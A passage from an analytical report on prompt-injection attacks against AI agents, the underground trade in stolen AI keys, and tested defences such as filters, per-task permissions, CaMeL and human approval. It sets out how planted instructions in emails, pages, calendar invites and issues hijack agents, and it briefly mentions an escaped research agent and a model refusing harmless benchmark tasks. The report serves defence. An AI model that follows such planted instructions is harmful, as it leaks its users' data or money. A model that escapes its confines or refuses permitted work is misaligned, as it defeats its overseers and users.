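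Nobody has published a reliable count of victims, and download figures reveal little because they can be inflated. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this by uploading a harmless skill and pushing its count past 4,000, which made it the most popular on the marketplace. Only 16 developers ran it in the first eight hours. Criminals were clearly targeting real users, but the evidence of losses is much weaker than for Nx.

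### Clever injection or wide access

An attack does damage only if the attacker controls an agent and the agent has access to something valuable, so it makes little sense to blame only one of these. It is more useful to consider how much damage the same attack would have done if the victim had granted the agent less access.

| Case | Type | How the attacker got control | Access that mattered | Likely result with narrow access |
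|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Email that evaded several defences | Everything the employee could open | A smaller leak |
| GitHub MCP | Demonstration | Public issue | Private repositories | No private data lost |
| ForcedLeak | Demonstration | Public form and a $5 domain | Sales records | Only the attacker's own enquiry lost |
| AgentCorruption | Demonstration | Chat message | All AgentCore agents in the region | One agent compromised |
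| Nx | Attack | Stolen publishing token | Developers' files and tokens | Fewer secrets and repositories lost |
| Cline | Attack | Issue title | Files shared with the release job | An issue in the wrong category |
| OpenClaw skills | Attack | False setup instruction | The user's computer | Only the contents of an isolated machine lost |

In the GitHub case, an equally successful injection would have been worthless if the token had been limited to the public repository. In the Cline case, it would have been nearly worthless if the sorting agent could only read issues and add labels, which was all it needed to do, but the agent could also run commands. Neither attack depended on especially clever wording, and with the same access, a cleverer message would only have worked more often.

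Copilot is designed to search whatever its user can open, so narrowing its access enough to make the EchoLeak attack worthless would also make the product much less useful. Stopping data from getting out was more practical. The researchers needed ingenuity to get data past several defences, and Microsoft could close the gap for all customers at once. The same remedy was practical for ForcedLeak, since a sales agent has to read sales records.

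On this evidence, the amount of access explains the size of the damage better than the quality of the injection does. The thefts from Drift's customers and from Vercel support this conclusion, because those intruders used stolen tokens and didn't have to trick a model. But these cases agree partly because of how they became public.

### What the public record leaves out

Documented compromises tend to involve agents with wide access, because a researcher who hijacks an agent with no access has little to publish and a thief has nothing to sell. Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 agents, 950 of which hold nothing of value, and the public hears about 20 of the other 50. Every known case will then involve wide access. Readers could correctly infer from those 20 cases that serious damage requires access, but they couldn't work out how often a hijacking does no harm.

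The companies behind the four main demonstrations all sold protection for AI agents. In May 2026, while still waiting for AWS to narrow the default role, Zenity (2026) announced that AWS customers could buy its protection for AgentCore through AWS's marketplace. Zenity raised $125 million that summer, according to Fortune's *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* (2026). This commercial interest affects which findings reach the public, because a security company gains most from a dramatic attack on a famous product and very little from announcing that an agent withstood everything its researchers tried. It doesn't make the findings wrong, and Microsoft, Salesforce and AWS all changed their products after receiving such reports.

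Real attacks may be undercounted because a hijacked agent sends valid requests from its user's account, so the victim may never notice. Microsoft can search its own records, which gives some weight to its statement that it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop with a GitHub token may have no useful records.

Malicious packages and skills are much easier to find than planted instructions, because anyone can download and examine them, and the Nx attackers published what they had stolen. This could explain why so many of the attacks with known victims involve malware. Criminals may also be hijacking agents by email without anyone noticing, or they may prefer malware because it works more reliably.

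## What criminals are doing and charging

In late 2025 and early 2026, several teams searched public web pages for instructions planted to hijack AI agents. They found thousands, but very few tried to steal anything. These searches couldn't cover emails that hijack agents, because those sit in private mailboxes. Criminals' advertisements, and the files they leave on their own servers, suggest that stealing the keys companies use to pay for AI models is a much better business for now than hijacking agents.

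### Planted instructions on the open web

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. A program picked out pages with typical phrases, a Gemini model judged the text's purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the real instructions were pranks, such as telling AI visitors to change their tone, and others asked AI assistants to recommend one business over its competitors. A few were attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, but Google considered them crude. It saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

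Google reported that malicious instructions on web pages became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from only 50 pages to 66.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions. 54 templates accounted for 95% of these, and the most common one told models to return random numbers. None of the ten most widespread templates, which cover nearly three-quarters of the instructions, contained a request for private data or money.

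Many of the people who planted these instructions were not attackers in the usual sense. Website operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, while less than 2% came from visitors' comments. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, another 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and around 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

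Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article. These rates are similar to those in Gray Swan's contest but probably overstate the risk of theft, since a model may return random numbers when instructed and still refuse to send its user's files to a stranger.

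Both searches started from known phrases, so they were most likely to find the clumsiest attacks. They would probably miss an instruction worded like an ordinary business request. The searches also left out mailboxes, calendars, private files and most social media.

Security companies that look for malicious pages have found more serious attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes instructions meant to trigger payments, leak information or destroy data. In its clearest commercial case, a page sold "military glasses" using a fake discount and fake customer comments, and hidden text on the page told an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. One wrong approval would bring more buyers to an existing fraud, so the scammer didn't need an agent with wide access. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this trick fooling an ad reviewer in actual use.

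Another security company, Forcepoint, found a page with complete details of a PayPal payment for an agent to make, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A second page steered agents towards a donation link on Stripe, another payment service. Several sites shared templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google saw evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

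### What an injection tool costs

Criminals have begun to sell tools for this kind of attack. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool exploits the fact that an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it.

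It isn't clear how well these tools work. One of the PDF files had the instruction in a place where an agent might never process it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, and it had not seen anyone use the email version regularly or at scale.

In the office-assistant example, hijacking eight mailboxes worth $20 each, or one assistant with all five connections worth $400, would cover the cheapest subscription at $150 a month. The subscription also costs far less than the $5,000 the example allowed for preparation, so a tool that worked would lower the break-even rate for everyone who bought it. The low price is a reason to doubt that the tool works, because someone who could reliably hijack $400 assistants with it could charge much more or use it themselves. However, some sellers may prefer a small, safe income, and other offers cost more.

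These tools have to compete with stolen logins, some of which are free. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed a collection released on Telegram in August 2026. Sellers give away such samples to attract paying subscribers. The data came from 5,871 computers infected with infostealers and included 9,213 unexpired session tokens for Google accounts and 1,763 for Microsoft accounts. Some of the tokens will have failed, because companies watch for such leaks and cancel the tokens they find, and every other criminal on the channel could try them too. But a working token gave direct access to the kind of account that an injection tool can reach only by deceiving an agent.

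Older prices suggest that anyone selling an injection tool faces the same problem. In Herley's figures, access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries cost $100 to $180, about the price of a month's use of the tool.

Thieves ask for much more when they already hold a particular company's data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Another criminal claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. These amounts come from a demand and a criminal's own claim, so they should not be read as typical prices.

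Proofpoint speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. It offers no data, but the explanation fits the work-averse attacker, who adopts a new method only if it opens enough additional targets. Hijacking employees' agents gains an attacker little if the employees themselves still fall for phishing.

AI has also made the old methods cheaper. Proofpoint sees criminals using language models to produce phishing messages faster and in more variety, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes advertisements for realistic voice bots for telephone fraud. Cheaper AI therefore doesn't necessarily lead criminals to hijack agents, because it also improves the old methods.

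Sophos found that many forum members were unsure what to do with AI and asked each other for help with basic setup. Some feared it would take away paid work such as writing malware. Since the start of 2026, more have advertised for specialists to use it for them. In March one member announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that supposedly sorts stolen company data automatically so customers can buy only the parts they want. If it works, it would reduce the cost of sorting, which makes much stolen data unprofitable, but Sophos has not verified the claim.

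### Why stolen AI keys pay quickly

A thief with an AI key can sell the access itself, so the thief doesn't need money mules, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, and doesn't have to search through files for something valuable.

Much of it goes to what Unit 42 calls transfer stations, resellers that pass their customers' requests to the real AI provider through a changing pool of accounts and keys. Many advertise in Chinese on marketplaces such as Taobao, and one offer for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost ¥32.9 (around $5). Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts that sometimes reach 70–90%.

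Some buyers are developers who want to save money, and others live in China, where US companies don't offer their leading models. Still others are AI companies that collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to one such campaign by Alibaba. That campaign mainly used fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic says the resellers behind such campaigns often use stolen keys as well.

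Victims' bills give a rough idea of what thieves can earn. The last column shows what the thief would have earned by reselling all the access at a discount of 70–90%.

| Victim | Unauthorised use | Possible resale income |
|---|---|---|
| User of the coding tool OpenCode, two keys | $449 | $45–135 |
| Another OpenCode user | $1,700 | $170–510 |
| Software architect | $25,000 | $2,500–7,500 |
| AI testing organisation | $600,000 | $60,000–180,000 |
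| Another organisation | Nearly $1 million | Nearly $100,000–300,000 |

On that assumption, a thief earns 10 to 30 cents for every dollar on the victim's bill. Stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, according to Herley. Thieves probably earn less than the table suggests, because brokers and resellers take a share and some thieves use the access themselves.

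Resellers can also use fake accounts to collect promotional credits and free trials. Kirk found a service called Poison Claude that used $100 promotional credits from AWS to sell access to Anthropic's models, and had nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta's researchers logged over 105,000 attempts to create accounts in one month, from 251 internet addresses. As long as fake accounts are this easy to create, resellers have little reason to pay much for a stolen key.

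A thief has to work quickly because the owner can cancel the key at any time. Unit 42 has handled cases where attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. Victims often react slowly. Many providers set no spending limit by default and bill only at the end of a billing period, so the owner may not notice the theft until the cost is large.

Ordinary computers are a poor source of keys. Okta found only 24 working AI keys in the free collection, about one for every 245 infected machines. The collection also contained 164 unexpired session tokens for Anthropic accounts. Servers and companies that store keys for their customers are better sources, and attackers targeted both in the autumn of 2026.

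### The thefts of autumn 2026

CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes a mostly automated campaign that took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers, which CloudSEK links to more than 400 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9 to 19 November, which works out at around 1,700 servers a day. The attacker got in through React2Shell, a flaw that had been public for about a year in software behind many Next.js websites.

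CloudSEK sells services that detect this kind of exposure, but it based its account on the attacker's own tools and a log of 1.9 million lines, which is better evidence than most victim counts have.

IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the attacker's software estimated each stolen credential's monetary value and tested the most valuable first. This attacker could take everything and sort it afterwards because each extra server cost almost nothing, whereas Herley's attacker has to guess who is worth attacking. The software tried stolen AI keys with about ten providers and ran requests on victims' Claude subscriptions. If a stolen AWS account did not yet have permission to use Anthropic's models, a script filled in the application form.

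Automation also reduced the effort wasted on failed attempts. The same attacker checked 2,939 WordPress sites for a different flaw and found it on only four (0.14%). Someone checking each site by hand would have given up long before the end.

Another operation, Bissa scanner, worked similarly and used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports over 900 successful exploits, which researchers discovered because the attacker left a server exposed.

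OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, has an optional Console service that stores a team's AI keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. On 16 October an intruder reached an old system at the company, and OpenCode told 1.4% of Console users to cancel their keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) gathers several users' reports of unauthorised use, ranging from under $200 to $1,700. OpenCode said only that the keys "may have been exposed", so the breach is a likely but unconfirmed cause of these losses.

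The Console also had a budget feature, but it could not limit a thief, who would send requests straight to the AI provider, not through OpenCode. Deleting a key from the Console didn't disable it either, since only the provider could cancel it. OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" without explaining how. If that is right, the thief may have wanted the models' answers more than money.

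In early November, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software developers, disclosed a breach. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, places it in a wave of attacks in which hackers steal AI access tokens and use AI tools to work faster. Such groupings can mislead, because the intruder in the WorkOS case turned out to be a researcher's escaped agent, not a thief.

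### Attacks that run at the victim's expense

A thief can profit from a stolen key without selling it. Anthropic points out that the thief can use it to run further attacks at the owner's expense, and that those attacks appear to come from the owner. This cover may be worth more than the money saved. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that paying for a model leaves a trail investigators can follow, so a criminal may want a stolen key even when a legitimate one would be cheap.

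In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen AI keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the activist got inside at least 14 of them. Members of the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The React2Keys attacker also ran some of the scanning on stolen cloud accounts. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims paid for most of the campaign.

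Suppose an attacker's AI agent uses $2 worth of model access on each of 10,000 targets, and 1% of the targets yield $100 each. The attacker takes in $10,000.

| Source of model access | Cost per target | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Official provider | $2.00 | −$10,000 |
| Reseller, 80% off | $0.40 | $6,000 |
| A victim's key | $0 | $10,000 |

To break even, the attacker needs 2% of the attacks to succeed at the official price, but only 0.4% with the reseller's discount. An attacker who uses a stolen key gives up the chance to sell the same access for about $4,000. But a key may stop working any day, so an attacker with many keys may have more access than they can sell in time.

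An attacker can also use one victim's account to search for other exposed keys, which can replace any access the attacker loses. The number of stolen accounts can then grow in much the same way as the Shai-Hulud worm spread, as long as owners don't close the accounts too quickly.

Attackers probably save more on labour than on model fees. After breaking into a software company, one ShinyHunters affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from more than 40 of the company's customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The SolarWinds intruders did similar work by hand over months, though they went much deeper into each network.

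Anthropic argues that autonomous AI lowers attackers' costs (c in the profit formula) "while leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged" (V), making previously marginal targets profitable. Payoffs do seem unchanged for customer records, but attackers can now also steal AI keys, so V has risen for any target that holds them. People still choose the targets, review what the agents have stolen and arrange the sale. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they give little idea of how common such attacks are.

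### Whether hijacking agents will pay

The record of planted instructions on the web is modest. This may be because hijacking agents is a bad business, or because too few agents can do anything an attacker wants for it to be profitable yet.

Suppose 10,000 agents read a poisoned page in a month. If 0.5% of them follow its instructions, and 2% of those can send money without asking their users, the attacker gets one payment. A payment of $150 would just cover the cheapest injection tool, if nobody reverses it. The attacker could have spent the month trying free session tokens instead. On these figures, even an attacker who knows about injection would be sensible to avoid it.

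But if the share of agents that can pay without asking rises to 20%, the same page brings in ten payments at the same cost. Google similarly says that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably in the past. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Google and Proofpoint both sell security products, so their forecasts of growing danger deserve some caution, although both admit that criminals have done little so far.

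The best evidence that injection can already pay comes from attacks that web surveys would miss. The Russian-speaking attacker who had sought millions of dollars for stolen data later began targeting AI companies. The attacker planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to reveal its credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. The attacker's own tools then switched to those keys and continued the attack at the vendor's expense. Over about four days, the attacker tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. The attacker ultimately wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach one failed.

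Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to take keys from services that ran LiteLLM. Unlike most agents that read web pages, these services held credentials an attacker could use or sell within minutes. The Russian-speaking attacker is also a counterexample to Proofpoint's argument, because they had an established criminal business and still found it worthwhile to try something new.

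So the second explanation seems more likely, at least for agents that hold keys. For agents that only read web pages, the outcome depends on whether their access grows faster than their resistance to malicious instructions. If the share that can pay without asking rises tenfold, but AI companies cut the share that follows the poisoned page's instructions from 0.5% to 0.05%, the page again yields one payment a month.

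## How well defences work in tests and in use

Better training can make models follow fewer planted instructions. A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, or make its stored tokens less useful to a thief. These defences change different parts of the attacker's calculation, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Defence | What it mainly lowers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Success rate | Benchmarks and contests |
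| Injection filters | Success rate | Benchmarks |
| Human approval | Success rate | A test with people, and approval rates in real use |
| Permissions chosen for each task | Value per success | Benchmarks |
| Rule of Two | Value per success | Argument only |
| Limits on exit channels | Value per success | Argument and demonstrations |
| Tracking where data came from | Both | Benchmarks |
| Short-lived or device-bound tokens | Value of a stolen token | Argument only |
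| Multi-factor authentication | Success rate with stolen passwords | Real accounts |

### Training and filters

AI developers train models on examples of planted instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. A company can also add a filter, a separate program that checks emails, web pages and other tool results and removes anything that looks like an attack before the agent reads them.

Many of these defences do very well against a fixed list of attacks but badly against an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users seeking forbidden answers from a chatbot. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because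 they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much it would cost to beat. A defence that takes $10,000 of work to beat could still deter a thief who expects to make $5,000. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the malicious instructions on public web pages are unsophisticated.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much cheaper attacker, a language model that revised each attack six times and was told only whether the attack had worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

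| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without any defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the filters still stopped between 36% and 71% of them. ProtectAI did best, cutting the success rate by a factor of 3.4. In the office-assistant example, the same reduction would lower the success rate from 0.1% to about 0.029%, and an attack on 100,000 assistants with all five connections would still make about $5,800. These filter results are for GPT-4o-mini, which is an easy target. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

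On every model, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks with the PIGuard or ProtectAI filter, because the filters also removed ordinary text that the agents needed.

Adapted attacks also got past PIGuard more often when the user's request was less specific. They got past it 17.3% of the time when users named the action and all its details, such as a change to a particular address, and 54.2% of the time when users told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list at a URL. An attacker can write a malicious entry on such a list as an ordinary task, so the filter has nothing suspicious to detect.

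Newer models resist fixed attacks much better without any added defence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. They warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune to attackers who adapt. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because training had made it cautious about material it recognised as designed for attacks.

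Google trains its Gemini models on variations of newly discovered attacks. Gavish reports that this has lowered the attacks' success rate without making the models less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Google also uses fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action or cleaning up links, which it can change faster than it can retrain a model.

### Permissions for one task

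Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because what the agent needs changes with every request. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. A program then checks each call against the rules. For a request to pay an electricity bill, the rules might allow the agent to read one file and make one payment to the electricity company.

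The model may still follow a planted instruction, but it can't do much with the permissions it has. This lowers the measured success rate in benchmarks because the attacker doesn't reach the goal. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Progent's rules reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A person would have struggled to tell some of the remaining malicious calls from legitimate ones.

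Ma and colleagues found that adapted attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. That is almost a sevenfold reduction, about what it takes to make the attack in the office-assistant example unprofitable. The success rate in that example would fall to 0.0147%, and the attack on 100,000 fully connected assistants would lose about $120 instead of making $34,000. Progent reduced agents' completion rate on harmless tasks by at most seven percentage points, far less than the filters did.

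The May guidance from CISA and partner cyber-security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK goes furthest in limiting what agents may do. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An organisation that followed this literally would disconnect the office assistant from its payment account and customer database, and probably from most mailboxes. That would remove most of what an attacker could gain, along with many of the reasons for having the assistant.

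The agencies also recommend checking permissions at every action. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The guidance presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure how much any of its recommendations would reduce losses.

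### The Rule of Two and exit channels

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

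The rule also covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out, such as fraudulent payments and deleted files, because it counts an agent's access to sensitive systems and its ability to make changes, as well as its access to private data and its ability to send messages.

The office assistant breaks the rule as soon as it has a mailbox and permission to send from it. Meta discusses a similar email agent and describes three fixes, each with a different drawback for the user.

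| Change | Work the assistant can no longer do alone |
|---|---|
| Read mail only from trusted senders | Handle enquiries from new customers |
| Remove access to private data | Answer questions that depend on earlier mail |
| Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves | Reply to strangers |

For most offices the last change is probably the cheapest, because the assistant can still read everything and draft every reply.

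Meta hasn't published a test of the rule. The argument for it is sound as long as each restriction holds, but Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. A thief could also take over a trusted sender's account. The rule applies to one session at a time, so an agent with long-term memory could carry a planted instruction from a session where it read strangers' mail into one where it can send money.

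Companies can also restrict where an agent sends data by giving it a list of approved destinations. The EchoLeak and ForcedLeak demonstrations both sent data out through approved destinations, so these lists need regular checks for weak entries. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually, and placing each limit as close as possible to the action it controls. For example, the payment system itself should refuse transfers above a fixed limit, because a hijacked agent can't persuade it to make an exception.

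Suppose such a limit reduces the payment account's value to an attacker from $200 to $20. The fully connected assistant is then worth $220, and the break-even rate rises from 0.015% to 0.027%. If the agent only pays small bills, the limit doesn't make it less useful to its owner.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models with an ordinary program between them. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to send Anna a summary of yesterday's meeting notes.

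1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Anna.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
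4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether the company's policy allows this data to go to this recipient.

If the notes contain an instruction to email a contract to a stranger, the second model may follow it but can't send anything. The planning model never reads the instruction, so it can't add the email to its program. The attacker can still make the summary false. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, the attacker can also change the address, and only the policy check would stop the email.

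In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on five models, giving CaMeL to every agent in a group reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even with no policies set. On a separate benchmark of professional work, it also reduced the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. If an assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month worth $2 each, that smaller loss would cost its owner $268 a month.

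Other researchers also found that CaMeL is very secure but reduces the number of tasks completed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of their five models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks beat CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though its designers had an interest in the comparison. CaMeL's results also depend on the setup, because the planning model needs information about the format of a tool's output before it receives any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

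Nearly all the measured gain in security came from older models. With CaMeL, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5 started at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero, so there was little or nothing to prevent. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends on attacks that aren't in the benchmark. A model's training may fail against a new attack, but CaMeL's planning model can't follow injected instructions because it never receives the text that contains them.

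CaMeL also handles some requests poorly. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list, the planning model would have to read the list to know which steps to write.

### Designs that followed CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent hand out work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They planted an instruction in the applications database. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated it as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

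They also prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness is general. If a group has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change what the group does, even if every agent is secure by itself. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It lowered the task completion rate by 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

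Agents that control a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before deciding each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

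Their system retained up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. The researchers could still trick the agent into clicking on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice, because the agent's program included a step for dismissing such notices. An attacker can't add a new step to the program but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

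*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a gap in how CaMeL tracks data. When a program skips a branch because of a secret value, the skip reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't mark this information as sensitive. One such leak reveals a single yes-or-no answer, and most systems of this kind tolerate leaks that small.

Tracking the origin of data doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as CaMeL does. ROPE, another 2026 design, accepts a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace that detail back to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for any kind of request, and ROPE lowered the task completion rate by no more than seven percentage points. Several of these researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. All these results come from benchmarks, which don't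 show how much work a company would lose when its employees make requests that the test designers didn't anticipate.

### What people approve

Many agents ask the user before they do anything risky. This should stop a hijacked agent if the user reads each request and recognises the bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, in real use, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

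According to Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall over time.

If the office assistant's checks worked equally well, the attack on 100,000 fully connected assistants would turn out as follows.

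| Check before the agent acts | Hijackings that get through | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $34,000 |
| Human approval | 86 | About $28,600 |
| Classifier | 11 | −$1,600 |

An attacker who designed commands to fool the classifier would probably do better, as attackers did against the injection filters. Anthropic also had a reason to favour the classifier, because the company was replacing manual approval with it for most Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic says business customers who use the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, but the most active programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

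People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably bad rather than dangerous, but the rejections show that users read them. An agent that asks once about an important step may get more careful supervision than one that asks about every command. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers what an action would do, what it would affect and where any data would go, since they learn little from the name of a familiar service.

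In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) rates human approval as highly secure, but says that it makes agents slower and less independent and that people tire of it. Anthropic's test suggests that the high rating holds only when prompts are rare. The Five Eyes agencies advise requiring approval for actions that do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and having the system's designers decide which actions qualify. If the agent decided, an attacker who hijacked it could tell it not to ask for approval.

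Approval also comes too late for some attacks. By the time a person blocks an email, the agent may already have read a confidential file, and it may have another way to send the contents out.

A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything important, works even if nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

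### Protecting stored credentials

The best-documented protection for access is multi-factor authentication. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% across the accounts they studied, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. At the second rate, a thief with a stolen password succeeds about one-seventieth as often. The researchers compared real accounts and did not assign the protection at random, so part of the difference may be because its users were more careful. Even so, the effect is far larger than any filter achieved against adapted attacks.

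How well a login prompt works depends on the attacker. Google reported in 2019 that a prompt on the user's phone stopped all automated attacks, 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. It can be worth a targeted attacker's time to trick one person into approving a login.

These figures don't apply to an agent's tokens, which work without a second factor once the user has approved the connection. The protections proposed for tokens are sensible, but the only evidence for them is arguments and individual break-ins.

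**Short-lived tokens.** OpenAI advises companies to issue credentials that cover one task and one destination and expire soon afterwards, and to keep long-lived ones where the model can't read them. The blogger manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, suggests a lifetime of about 15 minutes. Expiry would make old leaks worthless, including the keys from 2022 that still worked four years later in GitGuardian's tests. It helps less against a thief who acts quickly. The Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep renewing access.

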